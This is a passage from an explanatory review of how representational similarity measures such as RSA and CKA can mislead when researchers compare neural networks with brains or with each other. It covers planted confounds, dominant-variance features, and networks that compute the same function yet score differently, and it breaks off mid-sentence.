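Ordinary photographs don't contain a pixel whose position encodes the category. If false agreement occurs only with a marker this reliable and carefully placed, researchers who use ordinary photographs could reasonably ignore the problem.

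Study 4 answers only part of this objection. Its layouts only had to follow the category hierarchy, which colours and textures in real photographs may also do. But Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels by hand, knowing that the published human matrix showed a large gap between animate and inanimate things. Their pixel also identified the category perfectly, whereas a natural texture is less reliable and a network would probably combine it with other features, so it might raise the score by less.

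Dujmović and colleagues state their conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. At the end of Study 4 they call the mistaken inference from a high score "not just possible but also probable". They are more cautious when they admit that they haven't traced any published result to such a confound. A short conference version, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues, 2024), argues that such confounds "likely exist" in the datasets that researchers use. The planted markers support the more cautious position, because they show that a confound would be enough to produce the scores, but not how often one does.

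The experiments can still weaken a claim without identifying a natural confound. According to *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), data support a claim only if the method could have revealed the claim to be false. In Study 4, the claim that a network recognises objects by the same features as people was false by construction, and RSA did not reveal this. Anyone who relies on a high score therefore needs a reason to think that their own images would have exposed such a difference. The score on its own is weak evidence that the networks in published studies use the same features as people, although this argument doesn't show that they use different ones.

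*The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, proposed using RSA only to reject models. A correct model of a brain area should reproduce the area's similarity matrix, so a mismatch is evidence against the model, but several different models can match. Even rejecting models this way is unreliable, because a difference as minor as the strength of one unit can lower the score of an otherwise correct model.

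### Confounds in ordinary test images

There is direct evidence that the macaque recordings from Study 3 have a problem that was not introduced on purpose. The recordings are part of Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict brain activity. The benchmark is supposed to measure how well a network models object recognition, and each image shows an object pasted onto a random background. In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) tested whether the backgrounds contributed to the scores.

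They fitted a linear regression to predict the monkeys' neural responses from a network's activity, then tested it on 168 pairs of images. Each pair showed the same object from the same viewpoint on different backgrounds. When the network received the image the monkey had seen, the regression predicted the responses as well as usual. When the network received the other image in the pair, the regression explained less than half as much of the neural variation. This happened with all four networks they tested.

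The neurons must have responded partly to the backgrounds too, or changing the network's background would have made no difference on average. The networks and the monkeys may therefore have shared a sensitivity to backgrounds, which would be a real similarity, but not one in object recognition. Malhotra and Bowers add that the remaining predictive power could come from texture and shouldn't be taken as a measure of object recognition alone. Their score came from regression, not RSA, so the result doesn't establish a second-order confound. It does show that a network can score well on a widely used set of images for reasons other than the ability the researchers meant to measure.

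Categories also influence similarity scores when no pixels are planted. *Dogs aren’t Cars*, a 2026 conference paper, separates agreement about categories from agreement about individual images. When the test images span many categories, agreement about categories dominates CKA. Two networks that both keep dogs apart from cars can therefore score high even if they arrange the individual dogs differently. The best-aligned models in the paper's vision experiments were those with the lowest capacity, which would be surprising if CKA mainly measured how much rich visual knowledge two models share. Study 4 relied on the same effect, using a pixel to supply the category structure.

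Several 2026 studies of primary visual cortex (V1), the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, found other ways the test can determine the result. Earlier researchers had reported that untrained networks sometimes match V1 at least as well as trained ones. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) found that untrained networks matched V1 better than trained ones when given high-resolution images. This could have meant that early vision depends mainly on a network's design and needs little learning.

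*Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026) traced much of the untrained network's advantage over trained networks to image size. The gap appeared when the test images were larger than the training images, because the trained networks' scores fell. It was at least as large when the enlarged images contained no additional detail, so fine detail wasn't the cause. A single number for each image, its brightness, matched V1 as well as the untrained network did, so the network's score is little evidence of which visual features it shares with the brain.

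Experiments that held the networks' convolutional weights fixed ruled out brightness as the explanation for the effect of image size. Brightness had seemed to explain this effect too, because similarity in brightness ranked the experimental conditions in exactly the same order as the size effect did. The case illustrates how hard it is to identify a natural confound from correlations alone.

*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) found that the comparison also depends on how researchers normalise the data. The usual correlation distance changes when individual units have different average activity, even if those averages carry no information about differences between the images. Researchers can vary and check choices like this, as well as the order of the images. In the April study of untrained networks, two of the three participants had seen the pictures in the same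 order, which inflated the agreement between their brain scans, so the analysis used only pairs of images from different scanning runs. Dujmović and colleagues note that better design can remove biases of this kind, but confounds in the pictures themselves remain however carefully researchers record the responses.

*Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) simulated people's odd-one-out choices using one known model at a time, then tested whether the evaluation could identify that model. It did so less than 80% of the time, even with millions of choices and the correct model always among the candidates. These errors occurred without anyone planting a shortcut.

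The experiments with planted markers have had little independent testing. Dujmović and colleagues posted the work in April 2022 and revised it in May 2023. It appears to have been presented at a workshop in 2024 but not published in a journal, and there seems to be no direct replication or published rebuttal. The experiments also used old networks, such as VGG-16, which dates from 2014. Nobody appears to have repeated Studies 2 to 4 on current vision models, so it is unclear how strongly a planted marker would affect their similarity matrices.

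## Scores that follow the strongest features

The networks with planted markers scored high without having learned anything about the objects. A network can also learn two features well and still get almost the same score as a network that learned only one of them, because whatever varies most in the activity has the most influence on RSA and CKA. To test for this, researchers have to know which features a network computes, so they train networks on artificial data in which they control every feature.

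### Networks trained on shape, texture or colour

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) drew 100,000 pictures, each showing one of ten shapes with one of ten textures in one of ten colours. Every combination appeared equally often, so none of the three features could act as a second-order confound for another. They trained separate networks to classify the pictures by shape, texture or colour, and compared the networks using RSA.

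Pairs of networks trained on the same task scored higher than pairs trained on different tasks, but the size of the score was a poor guide to what a pair had in common. Two untrained networks, which had learned nothing, scored 0.62. That was the same as two networks trained on shape and higher than two trained on texture, which scored 0.41. A trained network also scored higher with an untrained network than with one trained on a different task.

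Texture was the hardest of the three features. Even before training, a simple classifier could read colour from the networks' activity most easily, then shape, then texture. To test the effect of difficulty more directly, Hermann and Lampinen replaced the pictures with strings of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was linear, meaning a weighted sum of the digits was enough to compute it. The hard feature was the exclusive-or (XOR) of two digits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum gives XOR, so a network needs an intermediate step.

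The representations of networks trained to report both features closely resembled those of networks relying on the easy feature. CKA gave results similar to RSA's, so the problem was not specific to one measure.

### An easy and a hard feature in one network

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann of Google DeepMind studied this imbalance in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. Their first network again received 32 binary digits. It had one output for an easy feature, the value of a single digit, and another for a hard feature, whether the sum of four other digits was odd, which extends XOR to four inputs. The remaining digits were irrelevant.

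In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard feature perfectly and applied both correctly to new inputs. They examined the layer just before the outputs, where each feature only has to determine one yes-or-no answer. They used linear regression to predict every unit's activity from the value of each feature and measured how much of the variance the prediction explained. The easy feature explained over 50% and the hard feature about 5%.

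Differences in variance between features can strongly affect a similarity score. Suppose a network computes an easy feature and a hard one equally well. It has only two components, one for each feature, and the easy one has ten times the variance of the hard one. Its CKA is 10/√101, or 0.995, with a network that represents only the easy feature, and 1/√101, or 0.10, with a network that represents only the hard feature.

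Real networks have other components too, but Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern with RSA. The network trained on both tasks looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy task and very different from those trained only on the hard one. The high score reflects a real similarity, since both networks compute the easy feature, but it doesn't show that they compute the same things overall.

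To test whether the network used the 5%, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann changed its activity directly. For each feature, they calculated the difference between the network's predicted patterns when the feature was present and when it was absent, then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference. This reversed the network's answer about that feature on every test item. Its answers about the other feature changed only when the shift along the hard feature's direction was extremely large. Reversing an answer took a smaller shift for the hard feature than for the easy one, as expected from the hard feature's lower variance.

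Other analyses can easily miss the hard feature too. When the researchers kept only the two strongest principal components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it performed at chance on the hard feature until they kept at least four.

Networks that compute only hard features can also score low against each other. Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on several hard tasks and others on several easier tasks that used the same input digits. By RSA, networks trained on the same hard tasks were less similar to each other than to networks trained on the easier tasks. Part of the similarity between the hard-task and easier-task networks may be genuine, because they draw on the same digits. But the easier-task networks can't do the hard tasks, so choosing the closest match by RSA would pick the wrong network. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and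 Saxe, 2025) shows analytically that two-layer linear networks can have similar representations without computing similar functions, and vice versa.

### Learning order and the two ways to compute XOR

Part of the imbalance comes from the order in which a network learns the features. The network in the first experiment learned the easy feature almost at once, but the variance due to that feature kept growing long afterwards, fastest while the network was learning the hard feature. When Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained a network on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the gap narrowed, though the easy feature still accounted for more of the variance.

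The variance a feature explains also depends on how common it is. A feature present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%, although the network computed both correctly. In transformers, the design behind current language models, features that the network had to output earlier generally explained more variance than later ones.

The other main cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that aren't equivalent. Hermann and Lampinen illustrate this with two small networks, each with two units in its middle layer, that compute the XOR of two binary digits. The first network has an AND unit, active when both digits are 1, and an OR unit, active when at least one is. It subtracts AND from OR to get XOR. The second has a unit for "only the first digit is 1" and a unit for "only the second digit is 1", and it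 adds them.

| Input digits | AND, OR | Only first, only second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both networks give the right answer for every input, but they discard different information. The AND–OR network has the same pattern for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so a later layer can't recover which digit was on. The other network has different patterns for those two inputs but the same pattern for (0, 0) and (1, 1).

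In the AND–OR network, the distance between "0 and 1" and "1 and 0" is 0, and the distance between "0 and 0" and "1 and 1" is 1.41. In the other network, these two distances are swapped. The remaining four pairs are at distance 1 in both. The correlation between the two sets of distances is −0.79, so RSA makes the networks look like opposites.

CKA is 0.2 because the two networks share only their weaker principal component. The stronger component of the AND–OR network counts how many digits are 1, while the stronger component of the other network separates "only the first" from "only the second", and these two are uncorrelated. The weaker component in both networks is XOR, the feature they were built to compute, and it has half the variance of the stronger one. If the variances are 2 and 1, CKA is (1 × 1)/(2² + 1²) = 0.2.

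The results are less extreme in larger networks. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that a wide layer probably contains some units of each kind, which would keep the correlations positive but lower than for an easy feature. Networks can differ less in how they represent a linear feature, because its simple representations are all equivalent up to a linear transformation.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann tested whether this variety of solutions accounted for the hard feature's small share of the variance. Instead of predicting the activity from the hard feature alone, they used 16 indicators, one for each possible pattern of the four binary digits behind it. Any function of those digits is a weighted sum of these indicators. The gap between the two features remained large when the network had learned them together. When it had learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the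 digits behind the hard feature explained slightly more of the variance. Learning order and the variety of solutions together could explain the imbalance in these small networks.

A feature's difficulty doesn't always predict how strongly a network will represent it. In one set of single-object images, standard convolutional networks represented colour, the easiest feature, most strongly. ResNets, which add connections that skip layers, represented shape most strongly, even though they learned colour first. In images with three objects and only two possible labels per feature, both designs represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. With dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, some small networks represented the hard feature slightly more strongly than the easy one. Researchers therefore can't correct a similarity score just by assuming that it overstates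 the easy features.

### Deleting components from a language model

The experiments above used artificial tasks. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether similarity measures detect the loss of useful information from BERT, an early transformer language model. They deleted the 768 principal components of its last layer one at a time, starting with the weakest.

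To see what was lost, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that receives only the layer's activity, to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative in sentiment. It was right 80% of the time with the full layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

They used the similarity score between BERT models trained from different random starting weights as the threshold for a noticeable difference. They counted a deletion as detectable once it made the reduced layer less similar to the original than those models were to each other.

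| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | About 55% | 75% |

Projection-weighted CCA is a version of canonical correlation analysis that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activity. The hundreds of weak components that helped the probe had almost no effect on the CKA score. By the time CKA detected the loss, the probe had lost more than half its advantage over guessing.

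The test disadvantages CKA because it removes the components that CKA weights least. CKA would readily detect a difference between two models in a strong component. Projection-weighted CCA, the more sensitive measure, also had a serious weakness. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different starting weights than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network.

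Ding and colleagues therefore ran broader tests, in which they ranked representations by dissimilarity from the most accurate one and correlated this ranking with the ranking by difference in accuracy. When the representations differed in how many components were missing, the correlation was 0.87 for projection-weighted CCA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.75 for CKA. When they came from different layers of the network, CKA did best on the same sentiment task, with 0.91 against 0.89 for Procrustes and 0.83 for projection-weighted CCA. Procrustes distance was the most consistent overall, but none of the measures predicted well how models would handle unusual sentences involving numbers, where the highest correlation was 0.12.

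### High scores without the task information

Ding and colleagues started with a good representation and removed information from it. Cloos and colleagues, whose work on scrambled components gave the formulas for CKA and normalised Bures similarity, instead started with a table of random numbers the same size as a set of monkey brain recordings. They repeatedly adjusted the numbers to raise their similarity score with the recordings. As the score rose, they tested how well a simple classifier could identify the variables of the monkeys' task from the artificial data.

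In one of the five sets of recordings, a monkey watched coloured moving dots and had to respond to either their colour or their direction. Its brain activity reflected which rule applied. When the artificial data reached a CKA score close to 1, the classifier still couldn't identify the current rule as accurately as it could from the real recordings. The same was true of scores from linear regression without safeguards against overfitting. A model could therefore match these recordings almost perfectly on either measure and still lack part of the information the monkey needed for the task.

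For each measure, Cloos and colleagues also recorded the score at which the artificial data contained most of the task information. In a different set of recordings from a similar task, this score ranged from below 0.5 for some measures to almost 1 for others. For angular Procrustes, a score above 0.5 was enough in that set, but the recordings on which CKA had failed required more than 0.8. No single threshold for a "good" score would therefore work across measures or experiments.

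The strongest principal component always appeared first in the artificial data. The weaker components had to appear much earlier for angular Procrustes than for CKA, so an artificial dataset could reach a high CKA score with many of them still missing. In the recordings for which Cloos and colleagues mapped the possible combinations of scores, an angular Procrustes score of 0.9 guaranteed a high CKA score, but the reverse was not true.

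They then replaced the recordings with random numbers whose components had the same variances, and the components appeared at almost the same scores as before. This suggests that the distribution of variance largely determines how much of a dataset a high score covers.

These artificial datasets did not come from trained networks, so the experiment shows that a dataset can score high without task information, but not how often real models lack it. Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment procedure may itself favour strong components. But when they compared the recordings with recurrent networks trained on the monkeys' tasks, the ranking of the networks still depended on the measure. The choice of measure also determined whether the networks matched the recordings better than a simple baseline that kept only each neuron's average activity over time.

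### Is uneven variance a bias?

One could argue in defense of the scores that a strongly represented feature really is a bigger part of the system. Lampinen and colleagues are somewhat sympathetic to this view. A feature's strength determines how large a disturbance is needed to change the network's answer, and it also affects later learning. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained new classifiers on the activity of a network that had learned both features. When both were highly and equally useful for the new task, the classifiers relied more on the easy one.

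*Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) provides similar evidence from natural photographs. It examined more than 10,000 features in a network trained on ImageNet and found that the network tended to learn simpler features earlier and rely on them more in its decisions. If so, a measure that emphasises strong features will often emphasise influential ones too.

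The variance a feature explains doesn't necessarily measure its importance. In the easy-and-hard experiment, each feature determined one output, so losing either one would have made the network fail half its task. Whether or not the imbalance in variance is a bias in the network, it can mislead a researcher using RSA into concluding that the hard feature is absent. Lampinen and colleagues base their argument on this narrower claim, which the experiments support.

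Weighting every component equally, as CCA does, wouldn't solve the problem, because many components are noise. The small network had only two outputs, so at most two directions in its last hidden layer could affect its answers directly. Researchers have to look at how the system uses a weak but important feature to tell it from noise.

The same difficulty affects comparisons with brains. Researchers often judge a model against a noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest score possible given the variability in the data. They commonly estimate it by measuring how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. If two people compute a hard feature in different ways, as the two XOR networks do, this ceiling excludes the feature. A model could then reach the ceiling without computing the feature. The networks trained on easier tasks did this when they matched the hard-task networks better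 than the hard-task networks matched each other.

It is unclear how much similarity scores follow the strongest features in real brains. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) reports that information about natural scenes is spread over very many dimensions, most with little variance. People shared these dimensions once their brain responses were aligned. This suggests that weak dimensions in the brain are not just noise, and that methods focused on the strongest ones miss a lot of what people have in common.

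### Variance and function in large models

The networks in the easy-and-hard experiments were tiny by current standards, and Lampinen, Chan and Hermann left larger ones to future work. Research on large language models has addressed the related question of whether the directions with the most variance matter most to the output.

*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) studied six models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In the final layer of the smallest version of GPT-2, two of the 768 directions carry 90% of the variance. On a sample passage, removing the variation along those two directions, while keeping their average activity, did not measurably harm the model's predictions. Keeping only the 32 strongest components, which hold 99% of the variance, raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 29 to 269.

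Quemy also shifted the activity by the same amount along different directions and measured how much the predictions changed. The average change was 0.12 for the eight directions with the most variance, 0.56 for eight random directions and 6.0 for eight directions chosen for their effect on the output. In this layer, the directions that would contribute most to CKA were therefore among those that affected the predictions least.

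*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) reports a similar result in GPT-2's middle layers. Keeping only the eight strongest components preserved about 95% of the variance but raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. In the larger Mistral 7B, the 128 directions with the most variance in one layer overlapped by only 4% with the 128 that best predicted activity in the final layer.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports angles of about 73° to 82° between the directions that determine a prediction and the main axes of variance in the final layer. These angles are weaker evidence because most pairs of directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

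Not all models concentrate their variance in this way. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that some language models need only one or two components to account for 50–90% of the variance in their middle layers, while others need hundreds. In Quemy's tests, the Qwen models concentrated their variance in the middle layers but spread it widely in the final layer, and the 70-million-parameter Pythia model didn't concentrate it anywhere. But *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, one component held 93–94% of the variance in two earlier layers and only 11% in the last.

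A component this large can determine a CKA score almost by itself. If two models each have 93% of their variance in one component, and those components arrange the test items identically, CKA is at least 0.99 even if the models have nothing else in common. The same paper also found that one component held 96% of the variance across image patches in DINOv2, a widely used vision model. Adding registers, extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image, reduced that component's share to about 4%.

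A few units can dominate comparisons between language models' representations, and *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) studied how these "rogue" dimensions affect cosine similarity. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that units with extreme activity in the last layer help models predict common words. This finding is compatible with Quemy's result if the units work mainly through their average activity, which Quemy left unchanged. CKA would miss this contribution because it subtracts the average before comparing two models.

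A feature's share of the variance can also depend heavily on the test items. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found a direction in a language model's activity that separates true statements from false ones. In the same layer, the direction's share of the variance ranged from 0.5% to 29% across seven tasks. A CKA comparison might therefore reflect how two models represent truth on one set of statements but hardly at all on another.

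Large models also agree more on broad distinctions than on fine ones. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared 16 language models on ordinary web text. RSA over all pairs of sentences averaged about 0.53. Counting only pairs in which at least one sentence was among the other's nearest neighbours lowered the score to about 0.10 for the smallest neighbourhoods. Agreement wasn't limited to broad topics, since RSA within groups of sentences with the same meaning was 0.50, slightly higher than the 0.48 for a varied set. It was 0.33 within groups that shared only their grammatical form.

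*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) tested whether language models with similar representations also reason in similar ways. Across 800 problems, average CKA between models was 0.90 on problems that most models failed and 0.83 on problems that most models solved. The pattern reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Models with random weights scored 0.86 against each other, compared with 0.61 for trained models, so much of the similarity probably came from the models' design rather than what they had learned about the problems.

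## Low scores between networks that do the same job

Two networks can also do the same job and still get a low score, as the two XOR networks did. A layer affects a network's output only through the weights applied to its activity. If a change in that activity gets zero weight or cancels out, it can alter the distances between items without altering the output. To treat a low score as evidence against a model, a researcher therefore needs to know which changes can lower the score without affecting what the network does.

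### Moving some of the items

Davari and colleagues compared a representation with an altered copy of itself. Let *X* hold the patterns of *n* items, with each unit's activity centred on zero, and let *S* be some of those items. In the copy, the items in *S* stay where they are, and all the others move the same distance *c* in the same direction. Distances within each group stay the same, and only distances between the groups change. As *c* grows, the CKA between *X* and the copy approaches

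[ ρ / (1 − ρ) ] × [ ‖mean of *S*‖² / average of ‖*x*‖² ] × √PR(*X*).

Here ρ is the fraction of items that stay put, so ρ/(1 − ρ) is 1 if half the items move and close to 0 if nearly all of them do. The next term, ‖mean of *S*‖², is the squared distance between the average pattern in *S* and the average pattern of all the items. It is large only if the two groups were already well apart. The average of ‖*x*‖² is the total variance of the representation. PR is the participation ratio,

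PR(*X*) = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is again the variance of component *i*. It estimates how many dimensions the representation effectively uses. It is 1 if all the variance lies along one component and *p* if the variance is spread evenly over *p* components.

The direction of the move doesn't appear in the formula because CKA weights components by their variance. A long enough move becomes by far the strongest component of the copy, and that component shows only which items moved. As the move gets longer, the score therefore approaches the CKA between the original representation and a single unit that is on for the items that moved and off for the rest.

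Network B from the cat and elephant example has one unit that separates cats from elephants and another that separates day from dusk. If both elephant pictures move far away, ρ is 1/2, the mean of the cat pictures has a squared length of 1, their average squared length is 2 and the participation ratio is 2. The limit is therefore 1 × 1/2 × √2 = 0.71. This is also the CKA between network B and network A, whose only unit separates cats from elephants.

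A move like this doesn't change the next layer's output if that layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of the move, however far the items go. Davari and colleagues also apply the theorem to two groups that a flat boundary separates. Moving one group parallel to the boundary leaves every item on the correct side and equally far from the boundary, so the same classifier works equally well before and after the move, but CKA still falls to the limit in the formula.

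The theorem also covers a single outlier. CKA subtracts the average, so if *S* contains one item, moving all the others one way is equivalent to moving that item the other way. The term ρ/(1 − ρ) is then 1/(*n* − 1). For 10,000 images with a participation ratio of 100 and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the average, the limit is 10/9,999, or about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 images have not moved relative to one another.

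### Tests on clusters and image classifiers

To test the theorem, Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 random points from a cube in 1,000 dimensions and another 10,000 from a second cube, separated from the first by a small gap. When they moved one cube in a random direction, CKA quickly fell below 0.2. The formula gives a limit of about 0.11. A nonlinear version of CKA also fell below 0.2, except at a setting that made it sensitive only to very close neighbours.

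The next experiment used activity from the last layer before the output of a trained CIFAR-10 classifier, for 10,000 training images. A linear classifier could sort these patterns into the ten categories with about 91% accuracy. Moving one category's patterns in a direction that didn't cross any of the linear classifier's boundaries lowered CKA towards 0, although the same linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image could also make CKA very low, but the image had to move much farther.

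These changes were made by hand to stored activity. In a further experiment, Davari and colleagues retrained whole networks to change their CKA maps. A CKA map gives the CKA between every pair of layers in a network, and researchers use these maps to study how different designs process information. Each network was retrained to reproduce the original network's outputs while bringing its map closer to a chosen target. The table shows the accuracy of a convolutional network and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 before and after retraining.

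| Change to the CKA map | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 85.9% | 88.7% |
| Higher CKA between first and last layers | 85.4% | 88.3% |
| Higher CKA between all layers | 85.5% | 88.5% |
| Lower CKA between all layers | 85.4% | 85.2% |

The convolutional network's accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. Its average accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images was also nearly the same, at 65.5–66.0% compared with 66.0% originally. Davari and colleagues also produced CKA maps that resembled a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, while accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%. The vision transformer lost 3.5 percentage points of accuracy when they lowered the CKA between its layers, so the map could not be changed with equally little loss in every network.

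Their method also removed a pattern that earlier researchers had used to draw conclusions about wide networks. In those networks, the CKA map contains a large block of layers that all score high against one another. After retraining, a network five times the usual width had a map much like a normal-width network's, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 93.2%.

The training procedure did not specify how to change the CKA maps. In the convolutional network with higher CKA between all its layers, the researchers found that the last hidden layer's representations of some images from a single category had moved far from the rest, which is the kind of shift the theorem describes.

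Similar accuracy doesn't prove that two networks compute the same function, since they may make different mistakes. The retrained networks learned to imitate the original's outputs, which makes large differences less likely. The exact cases are stronger evidence because the next layer's output doesn't change in them.

### Turning a ring of units

Moving a group of items changes the arrangement of the points a lot. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) examines a much more restricted change, in which a network keeps the same code but applies it from a different starting angle.

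In the simplest example, the inputs are directions on a circle and the network has four units with preferred directions spaced 90° apart. A unit's activity is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or 0 if the cosine is negative. The task doesn't determine where the first unit points, so the whole ring of preferred directions can rotate by any angle. The table shows the units' activity for four test directions, with the ring in two positions.

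| Input direction | Ring at 0° | Ring turned by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0, 0, 0.71 |
| 90° | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0 |
| 180° | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.71, 0.71, 0 |
| 270° | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.71, 0.71 |

With the ring at 0°, each input activates its own unit, so the dot product of any two patterns is 0. After a 45° turn, each input activates two units and shares one with each neighbouring input. The dot product rises to 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5 for neighbouring inputs but stays 0 for opposite inputs.

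Both codes fully represent the input direction. The output layer recovers it by adding up the units' preferred directions, each multiplied by that unit's activity. When the ring turns, the output weights turn with it, so the network's output stays exactly the same for every input direction.

We can calculate linear CKA from the principal components. With the ring at 0°, the four patterns have three components of equal variance. The turn removes one and leaves the variance of the other two unchanged, so linear CKA is 2/(√3 × √2) = 2/√6, or about 0.82. The usual RSA correlation is undefined for this pair because all six distances are equal when the ring is at 0°.

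The missing component separates 0° and 180° from 90° and 270°. A weighted sum of the units can tell these two pairs apart when the ring is at 0°, but not after the turn. CKA has therefore detected a real difference, but one that matters only for a task that treats the horizontal and vertical axes as special. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove only that the codes are equally good for every task that respects the symmetry, meaning that turning the input turns the correct answer or leaves it unchanged. This also holds when the units are noisy, if the noise depends on the input only through the units' activity.

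They also prove when a symmetry leaves the similarity matrix unchanged. Let *h*(*x*) be the pattern for input *x*, and let *g* be a symmetry of the inputs, such as a turn by 45°. The similarity matrix stays the same for all possible inputs if and only if a single rotation or reflection *O* of the activity space satisfies

*h*(*g*⁻¹*x*) = *O h*(*x*) for every *x*.

The ring of four units fails this condition. The patterns for 0° and 90° are at right angles before the turn and 60° apart after it, and no rotation can change the angle between two patterns. Some networks satisfy the condition because their designers built the symmetry into them, but most do not. A test on a few inputs can also be misleading, because those inputs may hide or exaggerate the change.

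The effect shrinks quickly as more units cover the circle. If each unit still responds to half the circle, the similarity of neighbouring inputs varies by at most 0.5 with four units, 0.10 with eight and 0.02 with sixteen. The effect remains noticeable with many units if each responds to only a narrow range of directions. Training can also reduce the effective number of units. In one simulation, 15 units lined up in four directions, and in another, a penalty on activity silenced all but four.

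Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same effect in networks whose units had learned their own preferred directions. They trained 1,000 networks to reproduce a handwritten Japanese character at 180 different rotations, and estimated the starting angle each network had settled on. The further apart two networks' angles were, the lower their CKA (*r* = −0.91). The starting angle was not clearly related to how well a network reproduced the images (*r* = 0.03). Subtracting pixel similarity, as Cui and colleagues do, can't generally remove this effect.

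### When a task determines the similarity matrix

A ring of units can change only by rotating. Braun and colleagues worked out the full range of possible changes for a simpler network, with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step between them. The hidden pattern for input *x* is *W*₁*x*, and the output is *W*₂*W*₁*x*. As before, the output weights can undo any invertible linear change to the hidden patterns, even one that changes the distances between them. The hidden layer can also carry input variation that is irrelevant to the task, as long as the output weights ignore or cancel it.

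They described every set of weights that minimizes the training error and asked which further requirements determine the hidden layer's similarity matrix.

| Further requirement | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|
| None | Almost arbitrary |
| Smallest overall map from input to output | Almost arbitrary |
| Smallest hidden activity and output weights | Unique |
| Smallest weights in both layers | Unique, but usually not the same as for smallest hidden activity and output weights |

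To show how little the first two cases constrain a network's hidden patterns, Braun and colleagues built a network that had learned where items belong in a hierarchy of categories, but whose hidden patterns formed the shape of an elephant. Its similarity matrix had a lot of structure, none of which came from the hierarchy.

They then let the weights of such networks drift randomly without increasing the training error. When a network's similarity matrix was not unique, its RSA scores varied unpredictably, whether or not the other network computed the same function. When both matrices were unique, the scores stayed constant. Even then, two networks that computed the same function didn't match perfectly when one had the smallest weights and the other had the smallest hidden activity and output weights. RSA scores therefore reliably reflected function only where constraints forced a unique similarity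 matrix, and a perfect score also required both networks to meet the same constraint.

Linear regression had the same problem as RSA. How well it predicted one network's activity from another's depended mainly on which requirements the two networks met, not on whether they computed the same function.

The proofs apply only to linear networks, but Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a nonlinear network that classified handwritten digits. They changed its hidden activity for 1,024 images until a plot of that activity looked like two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label, although its exact outputs changed. The researchers could also scramble the similarity matrix without changing the outputs at all, for example by adding hidden units that the output layer ignored.

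For networks that have solved a hard task well, *Contravariance Theory* separates the part of the similarity matrix that serves the task from the part that is irrelevant to it. Networks with equivalent outputs agree on the part that serves the task, but the irrelevant part can dominate the ordinary RSA score and make them look arbitrarily different. The paper proves analogous results for linear CKA. Such networks may therefore share more than their raw scores suggest, but to check this, a researcher would need to know which part of the matrix serves the task.

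### Distances in the same order

All the changes so far can alter which items are close together, but CKA can be low even without such a change. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) shows that two models can rank all the distances between items in exactly the same order and still fail a CKA criterion, such as a minimum score.

Their construction starts with patterns of length 1. It replaces every squared distance *d* with

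2 − 2 exp(−β*d*/2),

where β is a positive number. This function always increases with *d*, so a pair that was closer than another pair remains closer. Every item keeps the same nearest neighbours and the same ranking of all the other items. A rank correlation, which Nili and colleagues recommend for RSA, would therefore give a perfect score of 1.

If β is small, the distances keep nearly the same proportions and CKA is close to 1. If β is very large, almost every squared distance approaches 2, and CKA falls towards

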